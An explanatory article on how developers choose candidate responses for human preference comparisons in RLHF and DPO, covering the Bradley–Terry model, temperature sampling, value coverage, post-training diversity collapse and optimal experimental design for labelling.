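# Choosing diverse candidate responses for preference comparisons

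## How preference comparisons work and where the candidates come from

In a preference comparison, a person reads two or more AI responses to the same prompt and picks the one they like best. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these judgments and train models on them. The method suits requests that have no checkable answer. For example, nobody has a formula for a good reply to someone in grief, but most people can read two replies and say which they would rather have received.

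The best-known way to train on these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text, alongside supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify. Comparisons mostly shape style, along with subtle preferences that people find hard to quantify.

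Whatever the training method, a comparison provides information only about the two or more responses being compared, called the candidate set. Developers usually sample each response separately from a model, so comparisons rarely include views that the model rarely expresses. Other methods assemble the set more deliberately.

### One prompt, step by step

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one saying that healing takes time.

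A model that can already follow instructions first generates several responses to the prompt. The standard number is two, but sets are often larger. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Zhang and colleagues showed their annotators four responses.

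A person then chooses a response, and the developers store the prompt, the responses and the choice, which is the label. If all four replies were secular and the user is religious, the label records which secular reply they liked, but not whether they wanted a religious one.

RLHF is one of two ways developers can turn preference labels into behaviour. They first fit a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for each response. They train it so that preferred responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model itself to maximise this reward minus a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Without the penalty, training tends to favour responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

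The other way skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that the ideal result of that penalised training determines each response's reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The rest of the reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. The prompt term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so direct preference optimization (DPO) can train the language model on the labels themselves, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler to run, but it learns from the same labels, so narrow candidate sets leave it with the same blind spots.

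### From choices to rewards

Both routes need an assumption about how a person's choice relates to the underlying rewards. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of response A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that a person prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the first response's reward minus the second's. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Under this model, people can be inconsistent, but less so when the difference is large.

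The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward has no observable effect. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that when the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, comparisons can determine a feature's weight only if that feature differs between the responses. If no one ever compares a religious reply with a secular one, the data can't determine the weight on religious content. The reward model will still output a number for a religious reply, but that number comes from how the model happens to generalise.

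For a choice of one response from a set of k, the formula becomes

P(A chosen) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + … + exp(r(k)))

This is the multinomial logit model from economics, and it reduces to Bradley–Terry when k = 2, as Tang and Feng (2025) point out in *Beyond Pairwise*. Suppose a religious reader assigns the religious reply a reward of 1 and every secular reply 0. The religious reply wins 73% of the time against one secular reply and about 48% of the time against three, though the reader's tastes are the same. Anyone who infers those tastes from raw win rates will misjudge them without accounting for the other replies in the set.

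Many projects reduce larger sets of responses to pairs instead of using the k-way formula. The InstructGPT team turned each ranking into all its pairs, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave 36. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Other researchers score several responses with a reward model and keep only the best and worst. Tang and Feng criticise this for discarding information.

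Neither formula depends on how the responses were generated. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) makes this explicit in its set-up, where the k responses come from a joint distribution and need not be independent. Sampling responses independently is a convention of data collection, and developers can drop it while keeping the same choice model.

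### Temperature and independent sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / (sum of exp(z(j)/T) over all tokens j)

T is the temperature. A low value concentrates probability on the top-scoring token and a high value spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

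| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

To pick a token, the software lays these probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that interval, and takes the token whose segment contains it. It appends the token to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete.

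Independent sampling runs this procedure from scratch for each candidate, with fresh random numbers, so no response affects another. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) write this assumption out in full in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*. It means that the probability of a given pair is the product of the two responses' separate probabilities. Developers sometimes also vary the model and temperature. The five candidates per prompt in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), for example, come from four models at temperatures between 0.25 and 1.0. This is still independent sampling, because no model's output depends on the others'.

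Raising the temperature is a weak way to diversify a narrow set of candidates. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, studied its effect on recall, the share of plausible human text that a model's outputs span. In the simplified case they analyse, recall typically rises with temperature at first, peaks, and then drops below its value at T = 1. In most contexts only a few next tokens make sense, but a model gives every token some probability, and a higher temperature makes the senseless ones more likely along with the rare good ones. Errors then accumulate over a long reply. If a higher temperature raised the chance of a senseless token from 0.1% to 1% per step (invented figures), the chance that a 200-token reply contains none would fall from 82% to 13%.

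Zhang and colleagues compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in the responses. In the story-writing tests of *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), temperature notably affected the diversity of only one model's stories. Temperature changes how a model samples tokens, so raising it may only produce different wordings of the same secular advice.

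### The running example

Suppose that a model responds to "I'm struggling with a loss" with secular comfort 95% of the time and religious comfort 5% of the time, and that each candidate set holds four responses. Some real replies would offer both, but this example assumes that each offers only one.

Under independent sampling, the chance that all four replies are secular is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81.5%. The chance of at least one religious reply is therefore

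1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5%

With pairs instead of sets of four, the chance of including a religious response would be under 10%. That chance rises slowly with set size, passing 50% at 14 responses and 95% at 59, which is far more than anyone will read for one label.

Suppose that half of all users would pick a religious reply whenever they saw one. Out of 1,000 labels, about 815 would come from sets that contain no religious reply, and only about 93 would record a choice of one. This gap between the labels and what users want arises even when the sampling works as designed. Zhang and colleagues found gaps of this kind in real models and for common values.

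### Three criteria

Coverage is the share of candidate sets that contain at least one response expressing a given value or stance. In the running example, it is 18.5% for religious comfort and practically 100% for secular comfort. To measure it, a person or program must decide what each response expresses. Zhang and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and on hand-labelled responses it was right 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the value. Coverage measures only value-relevant variation, meaning differences that bear on what people value, so four secular replies of very different lengths score no better than four of the same length.

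Label efficiency is how accurately a developer learns people's preferences from a given number of human judgments. Judgments are expensive (Zhang and colleagues paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour), while extra responses are cheap to generate. A set of responses with high coverage can still have low label efficiency. For example, if the only religious reply in the set is badly written, nearly everyone rejects it, and the developer learns little about whether people like religious replies.

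An artificial contrast is a difference between candidates that comes from how someone built the set, and that changes what people choose or what their choice seems to mean. A model told to produce four distinct outlooks might write a religious reply that reads like a sermon, even though its ordinary religious replies just mention prayer. A devout reader might reject the sermon, and the label would look like a preference for secular comfort. Survey researchers have long known that the options offered can strongly affect what a poll appears to show.

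These criteria conflict. Making the responses more different tends to raise coverage, but past some point it also produces contrasts the readers would never have seen in ordinary use.

### Estimating an average or revealing a preference

Much confusion about sampling comes from running together two jobs that call for different sets.

To measure how well the current model serves people, a developer needs the average reward over its outputs. For the religious reader above, that average is 0.05, because one reply in twenty is religious and gets a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Independent draws give an unbiased estimate of this average. A set chosen to contain two religious and two secular replies would give an estimate of 0.5, ten times too high, unless the developer reweighted the results.

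The developer may instead want to know what the reader prefers, which depends on the difference between r(religious) and r(secular). The balanced set is better for this because the model's 95-to-5 split is unrelated to the reader's tastes. The developer can choose which responses to compare, as an experimenter chooses which patients receive a drug, rather than leave it to chance. Liu and colleagues treat this choice as an experimental design problem, where the aim is to learn the reward as accurately as possible within a limited labelling budget.

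A candidate's marginal distribution is its distribution ignoring the rest of the set. In the running example, it is 95% secular and 5% religious. Some methods diversify the set without changing each candidate's marginal distribution, but others change it on purpose. Methods that leave it unchanged are suitable for estimating averages.

### What each method changes

Independent sampling uses a source of random numbers, a prompt, and a rule that every response goes straight to the reader. A developer can change any of these.

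| What changes | How the set comes about | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| The random draws | Same model and prompt, but the random numbers behind the candidates are coordinated | Antithetic, evenly spaced and without-replacement sampling |
| The prompt | The model receives a request for several different responses, or a separate instruction for each kind | Prompting for a varied set; stratification by instruction |
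| The selection | The model generates a large candidate pool, and a rule picks a few responses from it | Determinantal point processes; distance-based selection; stratification by sorting the pool |

Most of these methods are forms of negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar responses less likely in the same set. Stratification means dividing the possible responses into groups and drawing from each. It appears twice because a developer can do this either by asking for a particular kind of reply, such as a religious one, or by generating many replies and sorting them into groups.

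One simple way to change the prompt is to ask for several answers at once. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compares independent sampling with two alternatives: requesting a list in one pass, and generating answers one after another with the earlier ones visible to the model. Both alternatives gave more diverse responses than independent sampling, at comparable quality.

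Selecting candidates from a larger pool uses computation in place of human attention. One way to select them is with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over subsets that favours items unlike one another. In the running example, the model offers religious comfort in one reply out of twenty, so a pool of 60 independent replies has about a 95% chance of containing such a reply. A good selection rule can then include it among the four that a person reads. If the model offered religious comfort only once in a thousand replies, the chance would fall to about 6%, and no selection rule could find such a reply in a pool that didn't contain one.

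## What independent sampling leaves out

Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four replies from 21 models, and on average only 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values. That is close to the 18.5% for religious comfort with the invented model in the running example. They also asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between replies, and people's preferences varied far more than the models' output.

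### What people chose

Zhang and colleagues described values using two dimensions from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who derived them from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy, tolerance of minorities and a say in political decisions.

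The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom." For each, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote short answers reflecting different positions on a value dimension. The researchers picked three by hand, one for each pole and one balanced. They added the model's default answer, written without any instruction about values. About 70% of the sets varied along one of the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

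The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each sample to the national population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose a favourite from four replies to each. Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression reply scored 1, a balanced reply 0.5, and a traditional or survival reply 0. A person's position on each dimension is the average of these scores.

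In every country, most people scored near the middle, but many fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. The countries barely differed from one another, perhaps because the prompts were so ordinary. A developer therefore couldn't capture the differences between people by writing one style of reply per country.

These scores exclude every case in which someone picked the default reply. People picked it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random. The default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, so people with those tastes had two suitable options where others had one, and these figures may overstate how well models already write what most people want. Including the default choices shifted scores towards self-expression, but every country still had a sizeable group on the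 survival side, and the traditional-to-secular scores stayed balanced.

### What the models wrote

The 21 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, answered the same prompts 20 times each at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o compared each reply with the balanced one from the survey and judged which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. It read each pair in both orders, and if the verdicts conflicted, the more confident one counted. It was less accurate on the traditional-to-secular dimension (80 to 84%) than on the self-expression dimension (88 to 91%).

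In English, nearly all the models scored in the secular, self-expressive quadrant. Only 41% of the people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions.

Two features of the scoring probably exaggerate this gap. It leaves out the default picks, which mostly agree with the models. The judge also gives the same score to a reply slightly more secular than the balanced one and a reply from the far pole, so a model with a mild but constant lean gets an extreme average. The direction of the gap is more trustworthy than the 41% figure.

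Sets of four independent replies covered traditional values 15% of the time and survival values 30% of the time. For example, GPT-4o's four replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all begin with "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind, and none tells the user to get back to work. The models can write the missing replies, since a prompt asking for diverse values raised coverage to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

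A model would have 15% coverage if about 4% of its replies to every prompt were traditional. It would also have 15% coverage if it always gave traditional replies to 15% of the prompts and never to the rest. Selecting from a larger pool of replies is usually an effective remedy in the first case, but in the second it does nothing for the other 85% of prompts.

Replies in French, Italian and Portuguese were a little more spread out, and some models' Hindi replies moved towards traditional and survival values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers might use translation to generate variety, but did not test this.

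The survey has other limits. The researchers favoured sets in which the replies were clearly distinct and equally plausible, so the prompts may not represent ordinary use. Participants judged replies to other people's questions and may have chosen for reasons such as tone. Two dimensions also leave out much of what people value. Zhang and colleagues reply that two are enough for a negative result, because a method that misses some of the best-known divisions in human values is inadequate whatever else it captures.

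### Measuring coverage

A judge that scores replies on predefined dimensions can detect only the value differences those dimensions cover. Two replies to "Help me talk to my mom" might differ over whether to confront her or keep the peace, but still score the same on both Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

The judge's errors are less worrying than they seem. If it had independently mistaken one in five secular replies for traditional ones, sets of four purely secular replies would have appeared to cover traditional values 59% of the time. The measured figure was 15%, so the judge must have made that mistake much less often. It could still have overlooked some traditional replies.

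Another approach is to ask people for their views and check how many of those views a model expresses. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans about 60 contested questions, three per person. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well replies from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped participants by their votes and counted a group's view as covered if its members gave a reply an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. Models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so a typical reply represented well under half of the views on a question.

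This method lets the people who hold a view decide whether a reply expresses it, but the score depends on how much weight rare views get. The question about gun control produced six viewpoints. A reply that covered only two of them, the most common (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 0.33 if all views counted equally and 0.66 if they were weighted by popularity.

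*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks existing crowd responses into separate claims and checks which ones a model makes, so it doesn't need a new survey. Whether the responses are new or existing, a view that nobody in the crowd voiced can't count as missing. The survey paper *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the reference list depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible.

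The easiest way to score the similarity of two replies is to compare their embeddings, which researchers can do without naming values or recruiting anyone. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The maximum similarity score is 1. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 25 models. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average similarity between replies exceeded 0.8.

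But replies to the same prompt share a topic, so they will look alike even if they disagree. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas and found that 20 to 32% also exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Still, a religious and a secular reply about grief could easily count as near-duplicates.

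Comparing replies sentence by sentence can match human judgments of similarity better than comparing whole replies. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of replies were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.42 with the similarity of whole-reply embeddings, and at 0.61 with sentence-by-sentence matching using the same embedding model. Embeddings may miss some patterns altogether. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories can converge on the same emotional arcs and types of opening even after training designed to preserve diversity.

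### Why temperature doesn't reliably help

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values expressed in the responses, probably because temperature acts on one token at a time, while a value usually takes many tokens to express.

Raising the temperature works well when the answer is a single token. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with "secular" 95% of the time and "religious" 5% of the time, a temperature of 2 raises the religious share to about 19%. It works less well for longer text. A letter of condolence that opens with "I'm so sorry" could go on to talk about prayer or patience, but extra randomness in the opening mostly changes it to "I'm really sorry". *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that temperature can correct lost variety in single-token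 answers, but that the quality of longer text falls quickly above a temperature of 1.

Raising the temperature widens the range of ideas in some tasks. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) collected human responses to three creative tasks. They counted a human response as covered if a model response was close enough to it in embedding space. The table gives the average coverage for five open-weight models, and the coverage that an equal number of other people's responses achieved.

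| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1 | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object | 20.8% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Naming unrelated words | 22.0% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 39.9% | 53.4% | 88.5% |

Coverage more than doubled on tasks answered with a word or phrase, where a different token is often a different idea. It rose much less for passages of fiction. This fits the token-by-token explanation, though the tasks also differ in other ways. Even at a temperature of 1, models covered far less than people did, and the gap was largest for the most unusual responses.

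Responses can also become more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 on story-writing. A measure of word variety rose from 0.23 in the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model. The average embedding distance between stories, which reflects how much they differ in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

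### Why drawing from many models may not help

A developer could draw each candidate from a different model, but this helps only if the missing value appears often in some of the models' replies. If four models each offer religious comfort 5% of the time, coverage is 18.5%, the same as drawing all four candidates from one such model. If one model offers it 20% of the time and the others never do, coverage is only 20%. In Zhang and colleagues' English tests, almost all the models' replies favored the same values, and training on replies from 21 models did little to teach the values those replies lacked.

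Evidence on combining models is somewhat more encouraging. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the average model scored 0.39, while the best replies from all eight models together would score 0.69. But this compares eight replies with one, so part of the gain may come from having more replies rather than from mixing models. When Yang and colleagues pooled models one at a time, each added model covered fewer new human responses than the one before, and the whole pool still covered less than a smaller sample of people did.

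Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026, on 25 measures. In newer models, replies from the same model were more similar on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while replies from different models were less similar on 14 of 21. Sampling repeatedly from one model is therefore becoming a worse way to get variety. Mixing models may be becoming a better way, but some of the largest differences are in vocabulary and in how replies open and close, which have little to do with values.

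Models do produce rarer alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, but the models also offered 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Of the replies that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river, so four drawn at random from that group would all use it about half the time.

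### How training narrows the replies

Slocum and colleagues trace part of the problem to preference training itself. Suppose a share p of people prefer reply A to reply B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The ideal result of training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is then

odds of A over B after training = odds before × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

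where β is the strength of the penalty, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of people prefer A, the odds before training are even and β is 0.1, the odds become 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one. A reply that a fifth of the population prefers all but disappears.

A slim majority can have a similar effect when the starting model already favours the reply that the majority prefers. In the running example, suppose that 60% of labels favour secular comfort over religious comfort. With β at 0.1, the religious share of replies falls from 5% to about 0.09%, and coverage in sets of four falls from 18.5% to under 0.4%. If the developer draws the next round of candidates from this model, the new comparisons will almost never include a religious reply, so their labels can't reverse the drop.

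The formula describes an ideal optimum with one reward for everybody, and real training may stop well short of it. Amplifying the majority's preferences can also be useful when disagreement is just noise. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point and also keeps its output varied. Slocum and colleagues' remedy is to control these two effects separately, so that a developer can preserve more variety without changing the pull towards the starting model. They got the best results from a compromise between standard training and matching the population's preferences.

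Preference training is only one cause, and in some models not the main one. Karouzos and colleagues measured the embedding diversity of Olmo 3's replies on 15 tasks after each stage of training. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
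| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | +/− in one stage | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity while learning from example answers, which came from two other models. On prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contested topics, it lost 78% of its diversity overall. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* also attributes the loss to supervised training, and reports that it gets worse as models grow. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, reports that the markers separating the user's turn from the model's also reduce diversity. Annotators' preference for typical text may contribute too.

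Some of the apparent loss of diversity is harmless. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes most of the drop to training that removes bad answers and combines several views into one longer reply. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on an instruction-following test and 38% on a coding test, so the removal of bad answers explains more of the drop on the coding test.

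Combining several views in one reply may serve users well, but it doesn't help a developer learn users' preferences. If all four replies about grief mention both prayer and the passing of time, any set drawn from them covers both values, but the developer still can't tell from a reader's choice which kind of comfort the reader wanted.

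## How the choice of candidates affects what each label teaches

A developer can use the Bradley–Terry model to calculate how much they can learn from each label about people's preferences. The amount depends on how much the candidates differ.

### The information in one comparison

Suppose again that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its numerical features, such as religious content and length. If w is the reader's weights and z is the first response's features minus the second's, then the difference in reward is zᵀw, the sum of each feature difference times its weight. The chance p that the reader picks the first response is the logistic function of that difference.

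Let y be 1 if the reader picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to w is (y − p)z. Fitting the model to a label therefore moves the estimated weights along z, and moves them further when the choice was more surprising. Averaging the square of this slope over the two possible choices gives the label's Fisher information, a measure of how tightly data pin down an unknown quantity:

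I = p(1 − p) z zᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the choice. It peaks at 0.25 when both candidates are equally likely to be chosen and falls towards zero as the choice becomes certain. The factor z zᵀ is a matrix with a row and a column for each feature, and its entry for features i and j is the product of the candidates' differences on those two features. Information adds up across independent labels. With enough labels, the inverse of the total information approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, so with a single feature the standard error is about one over the square root of the total.

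If two responses have the same value for a feature, that feature's row and column in the matrix are all zeros, so the label gives no information about the feature's weight.

In the running example, an independently sampled pair contains one secular and one religious reply with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%, so about 95 of 1,000 labels compare the two. For readers who assign a religious reply a reward of 1 and a secular one 0, each of those 95 labels contributes 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20, to the information about the weight on that difference. The total is about 19, which gives a standard error of 0.23 on a weight whose true value is 1. If every pair were mixed, the total would be about 197 and the standard error 0.07. A developer who samples independently would need about 10,500 labels to estimate the weight as precisely as with 1,000 mixed pairs.

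When readers choose from a larger set, the information each label gives about a single feature is the variance of that feature in the chosen response. If one reply in four is religious, these readers pick it 48% of the time, and each label contributes 0.25. If two in four are religious, they pick one of the two 73% of the time, and each label contributes 0.20. An even split is best for indifferent readers, but if readers already lean one way, the most informative set contains fewer of the replies they like.

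### How far apart the candidates should be

Replies can range from mentioning prayer in passing to being full of scripture. Suppose a developer scores religious content on a scale where each extra unit raises the reader's reward by 1, so the true weight is 1. The table shows how the distance between two replies on this scale affects what a label teaches about the weight.

| Distance | Reader picks the more religious reply | Information per label | Labels needed to match 100 at the best distance |
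|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 748 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 223 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 105 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 100 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 155 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 495 |

Moving the replies apart increases z but also makes the choice more predictable. Beyond a distance of about 2.4, the loss from predictability outweighs the gain from a larger z. At a distance of 6, readers with weights of 1 and 2 would both pick the more religious reply nearly every time, so we can't tell the readers apart from their labels. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about how good either player is.

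The best distance is about 2.4 divided by the weight, so it would be about 0.8 for a reader who cares three times as much about religious content. The developer doesn't know the weight in advance, so using a range of distances is safer than fixing one.

Wide contrasts are better if the developer only needs to know which side a reader is on. At a distance of 4, a single choice indicates the correct side 98% of the time, compared with 73% at a distance of 1. Moderate distances are better for learning how strongly the reader feels.

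A predicted tie can come from two different kinds of pairs. Two nearly identical secular replies are a predicted tie because z is close to zero, so the label teaches almost nothing. A rambling religious reply and a concise secular one can also be a predicted tie if the reader likes both religion and brevity. Here z is large and the choice is unpredictable, so the label teaches a lot about how much brevity the reader would give up for religious comfort. A selection rule based only on the predicted preference can't distinguish these pairs.

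### Choosing comparisons together

With many features, the total information is a matrix, and a developer needs some way to decide which of two matrices is better. D-optimal design picks the comparisons whose total information matrix has the largest determinant. For two features, the determinant is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the two off-diagonal ones. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. (Determinants can also measure how varied a set of responses is, which is how determinantal point processes use them.)

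Suppose a developer can buy 100 labels to learn the weights on religious content and length, and currently predicts that readers are indifferent to both. The predicted probability p that a reader prefers a given reply is then 0.5, so p(1 − p) = 0.25 for each label. On each feature, the two replies in a pair either differ by one unit or are the same.

| The 100 pairs | Information on religious content | Information on length | Determinant |
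|---|---|---|---|
| All differ only in length | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 90 differ in length, 10 in religious content | 2.5 | 22.5 | 56 |
| 50 differ in length, 50 in religious content | 12.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| All differ in both, and the religious reply is always longer | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| All differ in both, and the religious reply is longer in half | 25 | 25 | 625 |

If the religious reply is always longer, the developer can't tell whether readers like religion or length, and the determinant is zero. Making the religious reply longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the rest separates the two effects. The determinant is then four times as large as it would be if each pair varied only one feature, because every label gives information about both weights.

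Statisticians have used D-optimal design for decades, and several groups applied it to preference data in 2024. One obstacle is that p depends on the weights, which the developer doesn't yet know. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) replaces the terms that depend on the weights with a fixed lower bound. The design then depends only on the responses' features, so a developer can compute all of it before collecting any labels.

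A test of the D-optimal design used 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset of questions with ranked answers from several models, with five answers per question. A choice model fitted to the real rankings simulated the feedback. The design needed 150 rankings to order the answers as accurately as the closest competing method did with 500. On 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset with two answers each, it needed 300, while the closest competitors, including picking questions at random, needed 1,000. The gains might be smaller with real people, whose choices may not follow the fitted model.

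Mukherjee and colleagues choose which questions to ask about and take the answers as given. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, choose which few items from a larger pool to show a person, which is the problem of building a candidate set. This is hard because there are so many possible sets. A pool of 60 replies contains 487,635 sets of four. Their algorithm builds up the design in steps and examines only a random sample of the possible sets at each step. They report that on Nectar it cut the number of labels needed by an order of magnitude.

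Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) object in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that designs that ignore p aren't guaranteed to be optimal under the Bradley–Terry model. They keep p in the formula and estimate it from the labels collected so far. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit when comparing pairs, so the objection may matter more in theory than in practice.

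The method of Liu and colleagues also chooses who labels each pair. It gives each annotator a reliability β for each type of question, which multiplies the difference in reward. The information in a label becomes β²p(1 − p) z zᵀ, where p now also depends on β. For a reward difference of 1, the factor β²p(1 − p) is about 0.42 for an annotator with β = 2, about twice its value for β = 1.

Shen and colleagues compared D-optimal design with other selection rules on pairs of responses from three small language models. They used existing reward models in place of human annotators so they could check the learned rewards against known ones. One of the other rules picked the pairs whose predicted preference was closest to 50%. Another picked the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, much as some developers keep only the best and worst of several responses. With two versions of D-optimal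 design, the reward model learned the most per label and the results were the most stable. These versions did better still when the researchers retrained the reward model after every small batch of labels.

A drawback of using D-optimal design to learn about values is that it gives a weight on length the same importance as a weight on religious content. Rescaling the religious content scores to larger numbers doesn't help, because it multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor and so doesn't change how the designs rank. A developer who cares more about some weights than others needs a different criterion, such as A-optimality, which minimises the sum of the weights' variances and is affected by rescaling.

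Another weakness is that the features usually come from embeddings, which can be nearly identical for a religious and a secular reply about grief. A design that chooses pairs by how much their features differ is then unlikely to pair these replies. Shen and colleagues leave open whether embeddings that capture human values would differ fundamentally from those that work well for generating text.

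### Comparisons that are still undecided

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue that D-optimal design uses labels on the wrong comparisons because it aims to reduce overall uncertainty about the weights. They want the reward model to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair, which it can do despite some uncertainty about the weights.

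Suppose the estimated difference in reward is 2 for one pair, give or take 1.5, and 0.1 for another, give or take 0.4. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range lies above zero, so the developer already knows which response people prefer. The second range includes zero, so people could prefer either response. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and picks the pair with the highest result for labelling. The first pair scores −0.5 and the second 0.3, so the algorithm picks the second. A third pair estimated at 0, give or take 0.1, would score only 0.1, so the algorithm favours near-ties only while their estimates are imprecise.

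They prove that the savings can be large. One example has d pairs that each depend on a different feature. The true difference is a small ε for one pair and 1 for each of the others. A rule that always targets the least precise estimate keeps cycling through all the pairs until it settles the hardest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. Their algorithm stops asking about a pair once it is settled, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is about 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

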